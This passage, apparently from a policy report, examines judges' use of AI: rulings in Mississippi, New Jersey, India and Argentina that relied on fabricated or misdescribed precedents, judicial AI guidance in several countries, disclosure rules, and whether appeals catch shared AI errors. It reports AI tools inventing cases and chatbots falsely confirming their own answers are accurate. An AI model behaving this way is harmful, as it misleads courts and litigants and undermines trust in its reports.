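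CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, listed the errors in a letter to the judge on July 22. Some were quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and others were statements that CorMedix had never been accused of making. Three were misstatements of how real cases had ended. For example, Neals's opinion cited *Dang v. Amarin* as applying the "core operations doctrine", under which a court assumes that executives know about problems with their company's main product. But the judge in that case had rejected the argument and dismissed the suit, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

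A clerk who checked only that *Dang* exists would have missed the error. Lichtman had good reason to read the three cases because they had ended the way CorMedix wanted its own case to end.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then lawyers in another securities suit had cited it to support their case, and they agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out some of the errors. The opinion lasted little more than three weeks, and a trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges. The same errors in a published appellate opinion would have become binding precedent.

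Correcting the opinion through an appeal would probably have taken a long time. A refusal to dismiss a case normally isn't a final decision, so the company would have had to go through the rest of the case before appealing. Many suits of this kind settle first. Lichtman asked Neals only to correct the mistakes, not to reconsider the result.

In late August Neals issued a new opinion and again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Wingate's corrected order also left the Mississippi law blocked. The errors may not have affected either result. Both judges may also have looked mainly for better reasons to support the results they had already announced. An appeals court or a new trial judge, with no stake in the original ruling, could have helped settle the question, which is an advantage over having the original judge correct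 the mistake.

Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting in his chambers, but had not put the ban in writing. The intern's law school also prohibited it. The case fits the survey finding that several federal judges didn't know what their staff used.

Both judges also told Grassley that their vendor's citation-checking tool contains AI and that law clerks check its results. Neither incident tested the tool, because both drafts had skipped the usual review. But if Wingate's corrected order went through that review, the reviewers missed a nonexistent case. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. This should prevent citations to nonexistent cases like *Cousins*, because there would be nothing to print. It would prevent a real case from being misdescribed, as *Dang* was, only if the second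 clerk reads the printout.

### Two approaches in India

A trial judge in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh relied on four invented judgments, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. The losing side went to the state's High Court and argued that the fake judgments undermined the decision. When asked about them, the trial judge said this was a first attempt at using an AI tool, according to ApniLaw's *Supreme Court Calls Trial Court's Reliance on AI-Generated Fake Judgments Misconduct*.

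On January 21, 2026, the High Court recognised that AI had generated the judgments and added a word of caution. It then dismissed the challenge on the merits, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*.

The losing side took the case to India's Supreme Court, where two judges heard it on February 27 (Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026)). The judges treated a decision based on invented rulings as misconduct rather than an ordinary mistake. They also asked the government's senior lawyers and the national regulator of the legal profession to respond, and appointed an independent lawyer to assist the court, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*.

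The High Court's approach is defensible if only the correctness of the outcome matters. If the court examined real law and reached the same answer, the parties got the independent second look that an appeal is meant to provide. American courts do something similar when they disregard harmless errors. But the High Court already knew the trial judge's answer and may have been drawn towards it.

The Supreme Court went further in July 2026, in insolvency proceedings that Jammu and Kashmir Bank had started against a company called Essel Infraprojects. India's company law tribunal, which decides such cases first, had relied on several invented precedents. *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court set aside the orders of both that tribunal and the appellate tribunal above it, and gave the lower tribunal two weeks to decide the case again. In the court's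 view, a ruling based on such precedents is "no decision in the eyes of law", or void, as Mittal (2026) puts it in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*.

The case had therefore already gone through an appeal that did not fix the problem. This is evidence that appeals miss AI errors only if the appellate tribunal failed to notice the fake precedents. It may instead have noticed them and thought the result was right anyway, much as the High Court in Andhra Pradesh did.

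The two approaches give losing parties different reasons to check a ruling. Under the High Court's approach, a party who finds a fake citation gains nothing unless the result was also wrong. If a fake citation makes the ruling void, the party gets a new decision even if the result was right, and so has a strong motive to look up every case. More fake citations should then come to light, but some cases that the tribunal had decided correctly would have to be repeated. The motive applies only to fabrications, because a party who suspects that the judge misread a genuine precedent still has to persuade the higher court that the reading was wrong.

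### A chatbot's sentence in an Argentine conviction

In 2025 a criminal appeals court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a conviction because the trial judge had forgotten to delete a chatbot's line from the middle of the judgment. In it, the chatbot offered a revised section, without citations and ready to copy and paste. The defendant had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison. The appellate judges couldn't tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own, so they ordered a new trial before a different judge.

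The appellate court objected that a machine might have done the judge's reasoning. That could be a sound reason to annul a conviction even if every sentence was accurate, and the court did not have to find a false statement about the facts or the law. But the only visible evidence was a line that the judge could easily have deleted, so the court would not have noticed the same use of a chatbot by a judge who proofread the text.

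### When appellate judges use AI themselves

A few appellate judges have described their own use of AI in published opinions, mostly to find out what ordinary words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit considered whether an insurance policy covered a landscaper who had installed a trampoline at ground level. In a concurring opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT and another chatbot whether this was "landscaping". The court decided the appeal on a different ground, so the chatbots' answers did not affect the outcome.

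Newsom tried again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the victim. This time he asked three models, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording but had a common core, which Newsom found reassuring. Repetition shows that an answer isn't a fluke, but it can't turn three models into 30 independent opinions. If the three were as closely correlated as the leading models in the tests described earlier, their agreement counted for about 1.4 independent votes.

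In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals, the highest local court in Washington, found the evidence insufficient and overturned the conviction of someone who had left a dog in a hot car. The dissenting judge had asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in such conditions was harmful, to test what is common knowledge, and it said yes. The majority discussed this use of ChatGPT but was not persuaded.

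All these judges disclosed what they had asked, so colleagues and lawyers could repeat the question or object to it. Disclosure can also bring criticism. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes the Fifth Circuit's February 2026 remarks on a Texas trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI to supplement work on an election case. The appellate judges were not sure the interview concerned the case before them, but warned that the public must not think federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

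The trial judge was Xavier Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey of federal judges. The security company JetStream objects in a blog post that Rodriguez ran the evidence through AI only after finishing the opinion, to compare the results. If so, this was one of the safer ways to use a model. Other judges may decide it is wiser not to mention such experiments, and appellate courts would then know even less about which tools influenced the rulings they review.

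No reported case appears to establish that a trial judge and the judges who reviewed the ruling both used AI on the same question, but that is little indication of how often it happens. Federal appellate courts decide about 19,000 appeals from trial courts on the merits each year. If judges at both levels were regular users of Westlaw's AI research in about 5% of them, as roughly estimated earlier, that would be nearly 1,000 appeals a year. In some of these, the judges may not have used the tool at all, and in most of the others it probably caused no error. But if it did mislead both courts, nobody had to disclose it, and the ruling would look like any other that an appellate court affirmed.

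### The errors that nobody reports

The reported cases are the ones that someone caught, and the table shows how.

| Error | Who is known to have noticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented parties and quotations (Mississippi) | The state's lawyers | Comparison with the case file and the law |
| Nonexistent case in the corrected order (Mississippi) | Reporters | A search for the case |
| Two nonexistent cases in the order (Georgia) | The losing party | A search for the cases |
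| Misstated outcomes of real cases (New Jersey) | The company's lawyer | Reading the cases |
| Four nonexistent judgments (Andhra Pradesh) | The losing party | A search for the judgments |
| Chatbot's sentence in the judgment (Chubut) | The appellate judges | Reading the judgment |

Opponents or reporters found nearly all of these errors, and a search or a simple comparison was usually enough. Only the New Jersey lawyer had to read precedents and recognise that the opinion had misdescribed them, and that mistake was plain because the opinion had the outcomes backwards. None of the errors in the table is a plausible misreading of a real case, such as stretching a rule about commercial leases to cover home rentals. Experts might disagree about whether such a reading was wrong, and if it was, the ruling would not show whether a model or a judge had made the mistake.

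Reported cases could be misleading about which AI errors are most common, because some errors may be easier to catch than others. Suppose AI causes fabrications in 100 rulings and misreadings in 400, and people catch 90% of the fabrications but only 10% of the misreadings. The public would hear of 90 fabrications and 40 misreadings. Fabrications would make up more than two-thirds of the reported errors but only one-fifth of all errors.

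Suppose that courts start looking up every citation, and this cuts fabrications from 100 to 10. Reported errors would fall from 130 to 49, a drop of more than 60%, but the actual number of faulty rulings would fall only from 500 to 410, or 18%. Judges and vendors who relied on the reported errors could sincerely believe that they had nearly solved the problem.

The reported cases also come disproportionately from disputes in which someone could check the ruling. Mississippi's attorney general and a large law firm had the staff to compare a ruling with its sources. A debtor who never answers a lawsuit, like the defendants in the California study of default judgments, does not read the ruling closely and is unlikely to appeal. The winning side may be best placed to notice an error, because it knows which authorities it cited, but it has little reason to point out one that helped it win.

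A count of reported cases can't show how strongly the errors of trial and appellate courts are correlated, because it leaves out the errors that both courts missed, which matter most for measuring that correlation. Even when the appellate court caught an AI error, the losing party had usually pointed it out, so it is hard to tell whether the court would have found the error on its own.

Researchers could estimate the number of missed errors by having two people separately check the same sample of rulings. Biologists use this method to count animals they can't all see. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, and so probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 60. Together the two found 50, so about ten remain.

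That estimate is reliable only if the reviewers tend to miss different errors. If both used the same AI tool, their lists might share 28 errors instead of 20. The method would then estimate a total of about 43, only one more than the 42 they had found, even if the true number was 60. The researchers would conclude that the reviewers had found almost every error, when they had missed 18.

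## Official guidance to judges since 2023, and what it says about appeals

In 2023 UNESCO surveyed people who work in justice systems about AI. Up to 44% had used it in their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines, according to *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In December 2023, the judiciaries of New Zealand and of England and Wales issued some of the first guidance. The U.S. federal courts issued theirs in July 2025, the month in which the faulty Mississippi and New Jersey rulings came to light.

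Most of this guidance makes each judge personally responsible for using AI properly. Very little of it deals with appeals, and no court appears to have told its appellate judges to find out which AI tool the trial judge used.

### The same advice for trial and appellate judges

The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) apply to everyone from Supreme Court judges to members of the Tenancy Tribunal. The Judiciary of England and Wales has revised its guidance twice since 2023, and the current version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), covers both trial and appellate judges. The New South Wales courts' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges in Respect of Use of Generative AI* (2024) also cover both. Nine courts and tribunals in Queensland have adopted the same guidance as one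 another, which the barristers' journal Hearsay (2025) reprinted.

The English guidance suggests that judges use AI mainly for "non-definitive confirmation" rather than to find new information. This is sensible for a trial judge who knows the area well and wants a reminder, but it can mislead an appellate judge. An appellate judge may want confirmation of the ruling under appeal, and if the trial judge used the same tool, its agreement adds little evidence that the ruling is correct.

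The English judiciary also warns that language models often base their answers about the law on American and older law. If many models share this tendency, a trial judge and an appellate judge in London could both be drawn towards an American rule even if they used different products. The guidance advises each judge to watch for this problem, but doesn't address the possibility that it also affected the judge below.

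A few rules differ between levels of court, though not for the purpose of protecting appeals. In India, Kerala's High Court wrote its 2025 AI policy for the state's district courts, not for itself. New South Wales bars its judges from using generative AI to edit or proofread draft judgments. But the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that the High Court of Australia, which can hear appeals from New South Wales, planned to test AI for editing judgments in 2025. Such differences can keep two courts from relying on the same tool for the same task.

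### Permitted and banned tasks

Judiciaries agree that a judge must make the decision. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), written for the Canadian Judicial Council, tells judges not to delegate decisions to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program. Brazil's National Council of Justice requires human supervision of every judicial decision that uses AI. China's Supreme People's Court said in its 2022 opinions on AI that a system's output is only for reference and that a judge may stop using the system at any time.

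The guidance documents differ on the work that leads up to a decision. The table includes the Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) and the Federal Court of Canada's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Guidance | Legal research | Summaries and evidence | Reasons and drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
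| Judiciary of England and Wales | Not recommended for finding new law | Summaries allowed, but judges must read the documents | Analysis by public chatbots not recommended |
| Courts of New Zealand | Allowed with extra care | Summaries allowed after review | Legal analysis not recommended |
| New South Wales courts | Secondary research allowed, with checks | No analysis of evidence for a judgment | No use for reasons, editing or proofreading |
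| Queensland courts (Hearsay) | Allowed as a secondary tool | Summaries allowed after review | No use for decisions or reasons |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | Allowed as an aid | Summaries and chronologies allowed | No use for decisions; proofreading allowed |
| Federal Court of Canada | Recognised as a possible benefit | Data analysis recognised as a possible benefit | No AI in judgments without public consultation |

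Some American states allow more. Utah lets judges prepare draft documents with AI, and South Carolina allows AI drafts of orders and opinions under direct human oversight, according to the Victorian commission.

Banning AI from deciding cases does little to stop two courts from making the same mistake. If a trial judge and an appellate judge use a research tool that omits the controlling case, both can reach the wrong answer even if they write every word themselves. Satterthwaite argues that it is extremely hard to separate assisting a judge from influencing the decision. A summary that plays down part of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning.

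The New South Wales guidelines give the strongest protection on questions of fact. If judges follow them, a trial judge and an appellate judge will never both rely on an AI model's analysis of the testimony. But they may still use the same tool for legal research, and mistakes of law are the kind appellate judges are otherwise best placed to correct.

Some of the advice is also out of date. New Zealand's guidelines still refer to Google Bard and Bing Chat, which their makers have since renamed. The English judiciary tells judges that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal analysis, but in the comparisons described earlier, contract law professors preferred answers from AI to answers from other professors about three-quarters of the time. Judges who notice outdated warnings may pay less attention to those that are still correct. The Victorian commission advised courts not to list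 permitted tasks because the lists would soon be obsolete.

### Approved tools

Confidentiality rules can lead trial and appellate judges to use the same AI product. Most judiciaries forbid judges to enter private case documents into public chatbots, so a court that wants its judges to use AI on case files has to provide a secure tool. Buying one tool for everybody is usually simplest.

The Supreme Court of Victoria lets its judges and staff use only approved AI tools in case-related matters. Its judges include both trial judges and the Court of Appeal judges who review their decisions. The court considers confidentiality and other risks when it approves a tool. Those other risks could include both groups making the same mistakes, but the guidelines don't mention this.

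New Zealand's judges may eventually share a tool too, since their 2023 guidelines anticipate an in-house chatbot for the judiciary that would protect private and suppressed information. New York already limits judges at every level to approved products. *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (The Law Reporters, 2025) reports that at least four other American states had adopted similar rules over the previous year.

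Judges can protect confidentiality without all using the same model. A court could approve two secure products and make a different one the default for its appellate judges. Courts may also have different tools because they buy them separately. Victoria's County Court issued its own guidelines after the Supreme Court did, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI in Court proceedings* (2026). If the County Court also approves its own tools, its judges and the appellate judges reviewing their cases may use different ones.

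Felsky and Eltis recommend a formal assessment before a court introduces AI, and further assessments as the tools change. Their list of what to assess includes judicial independence, workload, backlogs, privacy, security, access to justice and the court's reputation, but it omits the effect on appeals. The Federal Court of Canada has promised to allow external audits of any AI-assisted data processing it adopts. An auditor could test whether its tools make the same mistakes as the tools used by the court that hears its appeals.

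### What judges have to check

The English judiciary tells judges to check any information from an AI tool before using it, and to check final research against current, authoritative legal sources. New Zealand and Queensland require similar checks. These checks should expose nearly all fabricated citations, but checking every case in an AI answer doesn't reveal a case that the answer left out.

New South Wales goes further, requiring judges to check AI research for "accuracy, completeness, currency and suitability" and forbidding them to substitute it for their own research by traditional methods. The second rule is probably the most useful one for appeals in any of this guidance, because a judge who also searches by traditional methods may find what the tool missed. Nothing suggests, though, that the drafters had appeals in mind.

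Suppose both courts use the same tool, which misses the controlling case on 80 of 1,000 questions, and a judge who does independent research finds the missed case three-quarters of the time. If neither judge does this research, all 80 mistakes remain after appeal. If only the trial judge does it, 20 remain. If both do it, and their chances of success are independent, 5 remain.

These figures are the best argument for making individual judges responsible, but the argument depends on busy judges repeating the work they gave to the tool. Satterthwaite calls the belief that they will do so the "myth of verification". Judges who redo the work by hand lose the time the tool was supposed to save. They also can't look inside a model to see whether flawed data shaped its answer. Felsky and Eltis want judges to verify AI output "to the greatest extent possible", but add that people may eventually be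 unable to check what newer models produce. The labelling experiment described earlier is another reason for doubt, since people corrected fewer AI mistakes when correcting them took more effort.

New Zealand's guidelines warn that chatbots may confirm that information is accurate even when it isn't, so asking a chatbot whether its answer is right is not an adequate check. An appellate judge who asks the trial judge's tool to confirm the ruling could receive the same false assurance.

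Using AI to look for omissions is more promising. In 2025 five American judges and a professor published guidelines through the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. Their suggested uses include checking whether the parties' filings misstate the law or omit relevant authority. Appellate judges could check the trial court's ruling in the same way, preferably with a tool that searches differently from the one the trial judge used.

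Judges in England, New Zealand and Queensland also receive a list of signs that a party used AI. One sign is that the two sides cite different cases on the same issue, which may not happen if both used the same tool. Another is that a party's argument doesn't fit the judge's general understanding of the law, but a judge who has just learned the law from the same tool will find that the argument fits.

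### How disclosure rules affect an appeal

In England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Under New Zealand's guidelines, judges don't have to disclose their use of a chatbot, on the grounds that checking its output should adequately deal with the main risks.

Other authorities give judges more discretion or require more disclosure. In interim guidance, the U.S. federal judiciary asks judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and leaves individual courts to write their own policies. Under California's standard, judges should consider disclosure if they use AI to create content for the public. UNESCO goes further in its draft guidelines of May 2025, asking judges to disclose AI use in drafting rulings and to mark the AI's text with quotation marks and citations. Colombia requires judges and court staff to disclose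 whether they used AI in a decision and, if so, how and with which tools.

These rules can give an appellant very different information about the same ruling:

| Disclosure rule | AI found the cases, and the judge wrote the ruling | The judge edited an AI draft | AI wrote the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general duty (England and Wales, New Zealand) | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure |
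| Documents written entirely by AI (Los Angeles, Riverside) | No disclosure | No disclosure | Disclosure |
| Text drafted with AI (UNESCO's 2025 draft) | No disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Any use in a decision (Colombia) | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |

In Los Angeles, a judge who rewrites only the final paragraph of an AI draft therefore doesn't have to disclose the use of AI, even if the AI chose the issues and precedents.

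When both courts might make the same error, disclosing the use of AI for research matters more than disclosing its use for drafting. The quotation marks UNESCO calls for would show which sentences a model wrote, but not whether its search had missed a precedent. Under Colombia's rule, the parties should learn which tool the judge used for research. An appellant could then repeat the search with a different tool, and an appellate judge could avoid checking the ruling with the tool the trial judge used.

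Even under Colombia's rule, the parties would learn about the appellate judges' AI use too late to object during the appeal. If those judges disclose it in their decision, the appeal will be over before the parties learn that both courts used the same tool. The losing party would then have to ask for a rehearing or go to a higher court, if there is one.

The Victorian commission recommends a public list of each court's AI tools, but doesn't think individual judges should have to disclose supportive uses of AI in each case. The list would let a party see at the start of an appeal that both courts had access to the same product, and the party's lawyer could then search with a different one. It would not show whether either judge had used the product in that case.

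According to the Victorian commission, a working group of the New York City Bar Association argued that disclosing a judge's use of AI could help a higher court review the decision, and the group called for serious consideration of a duty to disclose under judicial ethics rules.

Appellate judges still have to decide what to do with the information. Felsky and Eltis cite a 2023 case in which Canada's Federal Court reviewed an immigration decision that an applicant had challenged over the use of AI. The judge held that the court should uphold the decision if it was reasonable, whether or not AI had played a part, because any other approach would "elevate process over substance". Under this approach, disclosure helps an appellant look for mistakes but isn't itself a reason to overturn the ruling. The Argentine court that annulled a conviction over a leftover line of chatbot text took nearly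 the opposite view.

### What stays inside the court

Judges often learn more than the parties do about how court staff use AI. Guidance in New South Wales tells judges to require their staff to disclose any use of AI for research. In England, New Zealand and Queensland, judges and staff are expected to discuss it. The information normally stays within the judge's office. Judges of the Supreme Court of Victoria told the commission that important legal rules protect the confidentiality of work between judges and their associates. An appellate judge therefore can't count on finding out what a trial judge's staff asked a chatbot.

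Some authorities require internal records of AI use. Under Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that they used generative AI to help draft it, but the court's system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Kerala's district courts must keep a record of each use of AI, including the tool and how someone checked the output.

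Such records may not help the parties, who have no automatic right to see them. But researchers could combine them with appeal results to find cases where both courts used the same tool. Kerala's records could show only the lower court's use of AI, since its policy doesn't apply to the High Court. A Brazilian record of AI-assisted drafting could miss a judge who used AI only for research.

### Court tools under the EU AI Act

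The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk AI, which includes systems intended to help courts research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. AI that only handles administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk. An AI legal research assistant made for judges therefore falls under the strict rules. A general-purpose chatbot may not, even if a judge asks it the same questions, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

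The Act allows high-risk systems but requires the companies that supply them to manage their risks, test their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. The design must help users stay aware of automation bias. The systems must also log their operation automatically, and a court that uses one must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Logs could show which system a trial judge used and when, and perhaps what it returned. But appeals often take longer than six months, so a court that kept its logs only for that minimum period might delete them before the appeal was considered. Courts could avoid this by keeping logs until the last possible appeal had ended. The Act does not expressly allow litigants to see them.

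The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The rules for high-risk AI systems used in courts were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Suppliers have to show that each system is accurate enough for its purpose. They don't have to show that its errors differ from those of the system the appellate court uses, so two products could meet the requirements and still share most of their errors.

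### The closest the guidance comes to shared tools

The guidance for judges in England, New Zealand, New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, and on the Federal Court of Canada, doesn't discuss how appellate judges should review a ruling made with AI. One reason may be that people expected trial judges to use AI most. The New York City Bar Association's *AI and the NYS Judiciary* quotes U.S. Chief Justice John Roberts, who predicted in 2023 that AI would significantly affect judicial work, "particularly at the trial level".

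Satterthwaite pays more attention to appeals. Drawing on a UNESCO handbook, she warns that judges may be unable to explain how an opaque AI system reached its answer, which makes decisions based on it harder to justify and to appeal. The handbook also describes the danger that judges may start to give reasons for departing from the system's answer instead of reasons for their own decision. If trial and appellate judges both did this, an appeal would partly review the system's answer, which neither court had reached independently.

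She also points out that procedural decisions can affect people's rights as much as final rulings do, and that there may be no meaningful way to appeal them. If AI puts a case in the wrong category, for example, the mistake may cause a delay that no later ruling can undo.

A few texts consider what happens when many judges depend on one source. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice advises "the most extreme reservations" about systems that show judges what their colleagues decided and lock them into following the majority. Felsky and Eltis warn that too much reliance on any proprietary AI, whether a company or a government paid for it, could compromise judicial independence. Satterthwaite calls a related danger "epistemic capture". AI systems learn from patterns in past cases and favour the most common solutions, so judges who rely on them may find it harder to depart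 from the usual answer. Her example is software that encourages Chinese judges to conform.

These warnings nearly address the problem of correlated errors, but they mainly concern control over judges and the development of the law. The usual remedy, which Satterthwaite recommends, is to let judges choose the tools. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which 16 countries had signed by mid-2025, also requires its members to protect judicial independence. But judges free from company or government control could still choose one excellent product for every court, and appellate judges could then miss the trial judges' mistakes.

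### The case for leaving it to individual judges

There are good reasons not to regulate every judge's research. Judges at both levels have to be free from outside pressure. In December 2025 the British justice minister Baroness Levitt left the matter to the courts, telling Parliament that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies (Levitt 2025, *Courts*). Judges have also long consulted law clerks without telling the parties what the clerks said. The Canadian guidelines encourage such help as long as the judge makes the decision.

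Letting judges choose their own tools may also preserve some variety, since one might use a legal research product, another a general chatbot and a third neither. If a court system required appellate judges to use a different tool from trial judges, that tool might be worse, and appellate judges could then overturn more correct rulings.

Judges of the Supreme Court of Victoria told the law reform commission that they would not support restricting or disclosing AI use that merely supported a judge's decision. They argued that a court's reasons "stand on their own" and that "if they contain error they may be corrected on appeal".

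This argument is persuasive when the error is visible in the reasons, or when the appellate judges work independently enough to find it. It is weaker when the trial judge's research tool missed a precedent, because the reasons may look complete without it. The court has since adopted guidelines that limit its trial and appellate judges to tools approved through the same process. If an appellate judge uses the same tool as the trial judge, the appeal is a less reliable safeguard than the argument assumes.

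Personal responsibility also requires information that appellate judges don't have. An appellate judge can read the documents, check every citation and write the judgment without AI help, and still not know that the research tool on the office computer had misled the trial judge. A trial court could name the tool in a line of text sent with the case file. Judges at both levels would still be free to use whatever tools they liked, but none of these judiciaries asks for this.

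## Legal argument over deference, disclosure and separate tools

Court guidance leaves the standard of review unchanged when a trial judge has used AI. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana state appellate judge who uses AI in his work, asks whether appellate judges should stop deferring to the trial judge in such cases. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* quotes his reason for treating judges' AI mistakes as more serious than lawyers': "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

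### The case for reviewing AI-assisted findings afresh

Appellate judges already decide questions of law de novo. Schlegel argues that they should review findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages the same way whenever AI played a part in them. A higher court can test a human judge's explanation of how she weighed the evidence, but even an AI system's makers often can't say how it reached an answer, and the appellate court normally can't examine its training data for bias. Appellate courts also defer to trial judges because they watched the witnesses and managed the trial, which may not justify deferring to a machine's work.

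The argument against deference is most convincing when the judge relies on a model for the very judgment that deference is meant to protect. Suppose a judge hears a week of testimony about a back injury, asks a model what the injury is worth and awards the $400,000 it suggests. That figure came from a model that did not hear the witnesses. If the judge only used the model to find passages in the transcript and then decided whom to believe, the reason for deference mostly still applies.

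The point about opacity is weaker. Appellate judges can't look inside a human judge's mind either. They compare the stated reasons with the record, and they can do the same with reasons that a model drafted. Hidden bias is a problem, because a model might undervalue the injuries of one group of plaintiffs without any single ruling revealing it. But judges conducting de novo review would probably miss the pattern too, because they review one case at a time.

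The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) gives three justifications for deference that don't depend on the trial judge having seen the witnesses. Trial judges become expert at finding facts because they do it so often. Repeating their work on appeal would use a huge amount of court resources and add very little accuracy. And parties who have put their resources into persuading one judge shouldn't have to persuade three more. A trial judge's reliance on AI weakens the first justification but not the other two.

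### What fresh review would cost, and what it would miss

Schlegel concedes that de novo review would add to appellate workloads and could slow the courts. Suppose 1,000 federal appeals a year challenged findings made with AI help, and deciding the facts afresh took each of three judges 20 extra hours. That would be 60,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 30 judges. Other litigants might be harmed, as they were when immigration cases surged in two federal appellate courts and reversals in unrelated civil appeals fell.

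The rule would also work only if the appellate court knew that the trial judge had used AI. Most American judges don't have to disclose this, and judges who disclosed it would lose the deference given to those who kept quiet. A judge who wanted to avoid reversal would have a reason not to disclose AI use, or to avoid a tool that would have improved the ruling.

Even full disclosure might not show which findings to review afresh. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that judges ask AI tools for the controlling authorities on a subject, or whether the law supports a party's filings. AI can shape a ruling this way without drafting any of it. Suppose a model prepares a timeline of a contract dispute and leaves out an email showing that the seller learned of the defect in March. The judge then finds that the seller learned of it in May. The omission caused that mistake, even though nothing in the finding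 came from the model.

Finally, de novo review isn't necessarily independent. Suppose losing parties appeal 100 wrong findings to judges who, deciding for themselves, err 10% of the time. If their errors are independent of the trial court's, de novo review corrects 90 of the findings. If they use the trial judge's tool and the error correlation is 0.8, it corrects only 18. If they instead read the record without the tool but defer to the trial court, they still see 90 of the mistakes, but suppose they feel sure enough to reverse only a third of them, or 30. Deferential review by independent readers would then correct more errors than de novo review with a shared tool.

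Schlegel does want human judges to re-examine the facts, but the extra reading would tempt them to ask a model for a summary.

### When a judge signs a lawyer's draft

Courts have long reviewed rulings that someone other than the judge wrote. In 1975 a committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man as recreation director of Bessemer City, North Carolina, over a 39-year-old schoolteacher, the only woman among the eight applicants. She sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyers to draft detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft.

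The federal appellate court examined the findings especially closely because of how the trial judge had prepared them, and reversed. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the teacher's victory. The justices held that even findings a judge copies word for word from the winning side are the court's own, and that appellate judges may overturn them only for clear error. They also saw no reason to doubt that the findings in this case were the judge's own conclusions, since the judge had set the framework, heard the city's objections and changed the draft.

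One disputed finding shows why hearing a witness can matter. The woman on the committee testified that she had made a "comment" to the successful candidate about how his new wife would feel about the job. The trial judge took this as a joke, while the appellate judges, reading the transcript, took it as evidence that the committee had questioned men about their families too. In the opinion's text on FindLaw, the justices reason that the witness's tone of voice might have settled the point. A transcript doesn't record tone, so a language model that summarises it also lacks that evidence.

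In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, Justice Blackmun would not join the statement that the same deference applies to findings based wholly on documents, and Justice Powell feared that overworked appellate courts would invoke deference instead of reading the record. Both concerns apply to AI summaries of long files, because these summaries are most useful when there are many documents and judges are busy.

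The rule has limits. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a Georgia judge had privately asked the state's lawyers to draft an opinion rejecting a condemned man's claim, then signed it unchanged. The opinion discussed statements by a witness who had never testified. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether such findings deserved a presumption of correctness. It noted that it had never ruled on whether a judge may lawfully copy one side's draft after requesting it privately, without giving the other side a chance to respond, or when the text has signs that the judge may not have read it.

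An AI draft can easily meet versions of all three conditions. The judge gets it in private, neither side can respond to it before the ruling, and an invented witness or case is a sign that nobody read the draft carefully. American lawyers who want closer review of a ruling based on an AI draft may therefore find *Jefferson* more useful than *Anderson*.

Canada's leading case involved more copying. A boy suffered permanent brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured during a high-risk delivery, and the trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. The judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's written submissions without acknowledging it. British Columbia's appellate court ordered a new trial because it wasn't satisfied that the judge had thought independently.

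In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. They presumed the trial judge had acted with integrity and impartiality. To rebut this, the losing side needed strong evidence that would lead a reasonable person to conclude the judge had not put his mind to the issues. The copying wasn't enough, because the judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, stated the final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages.

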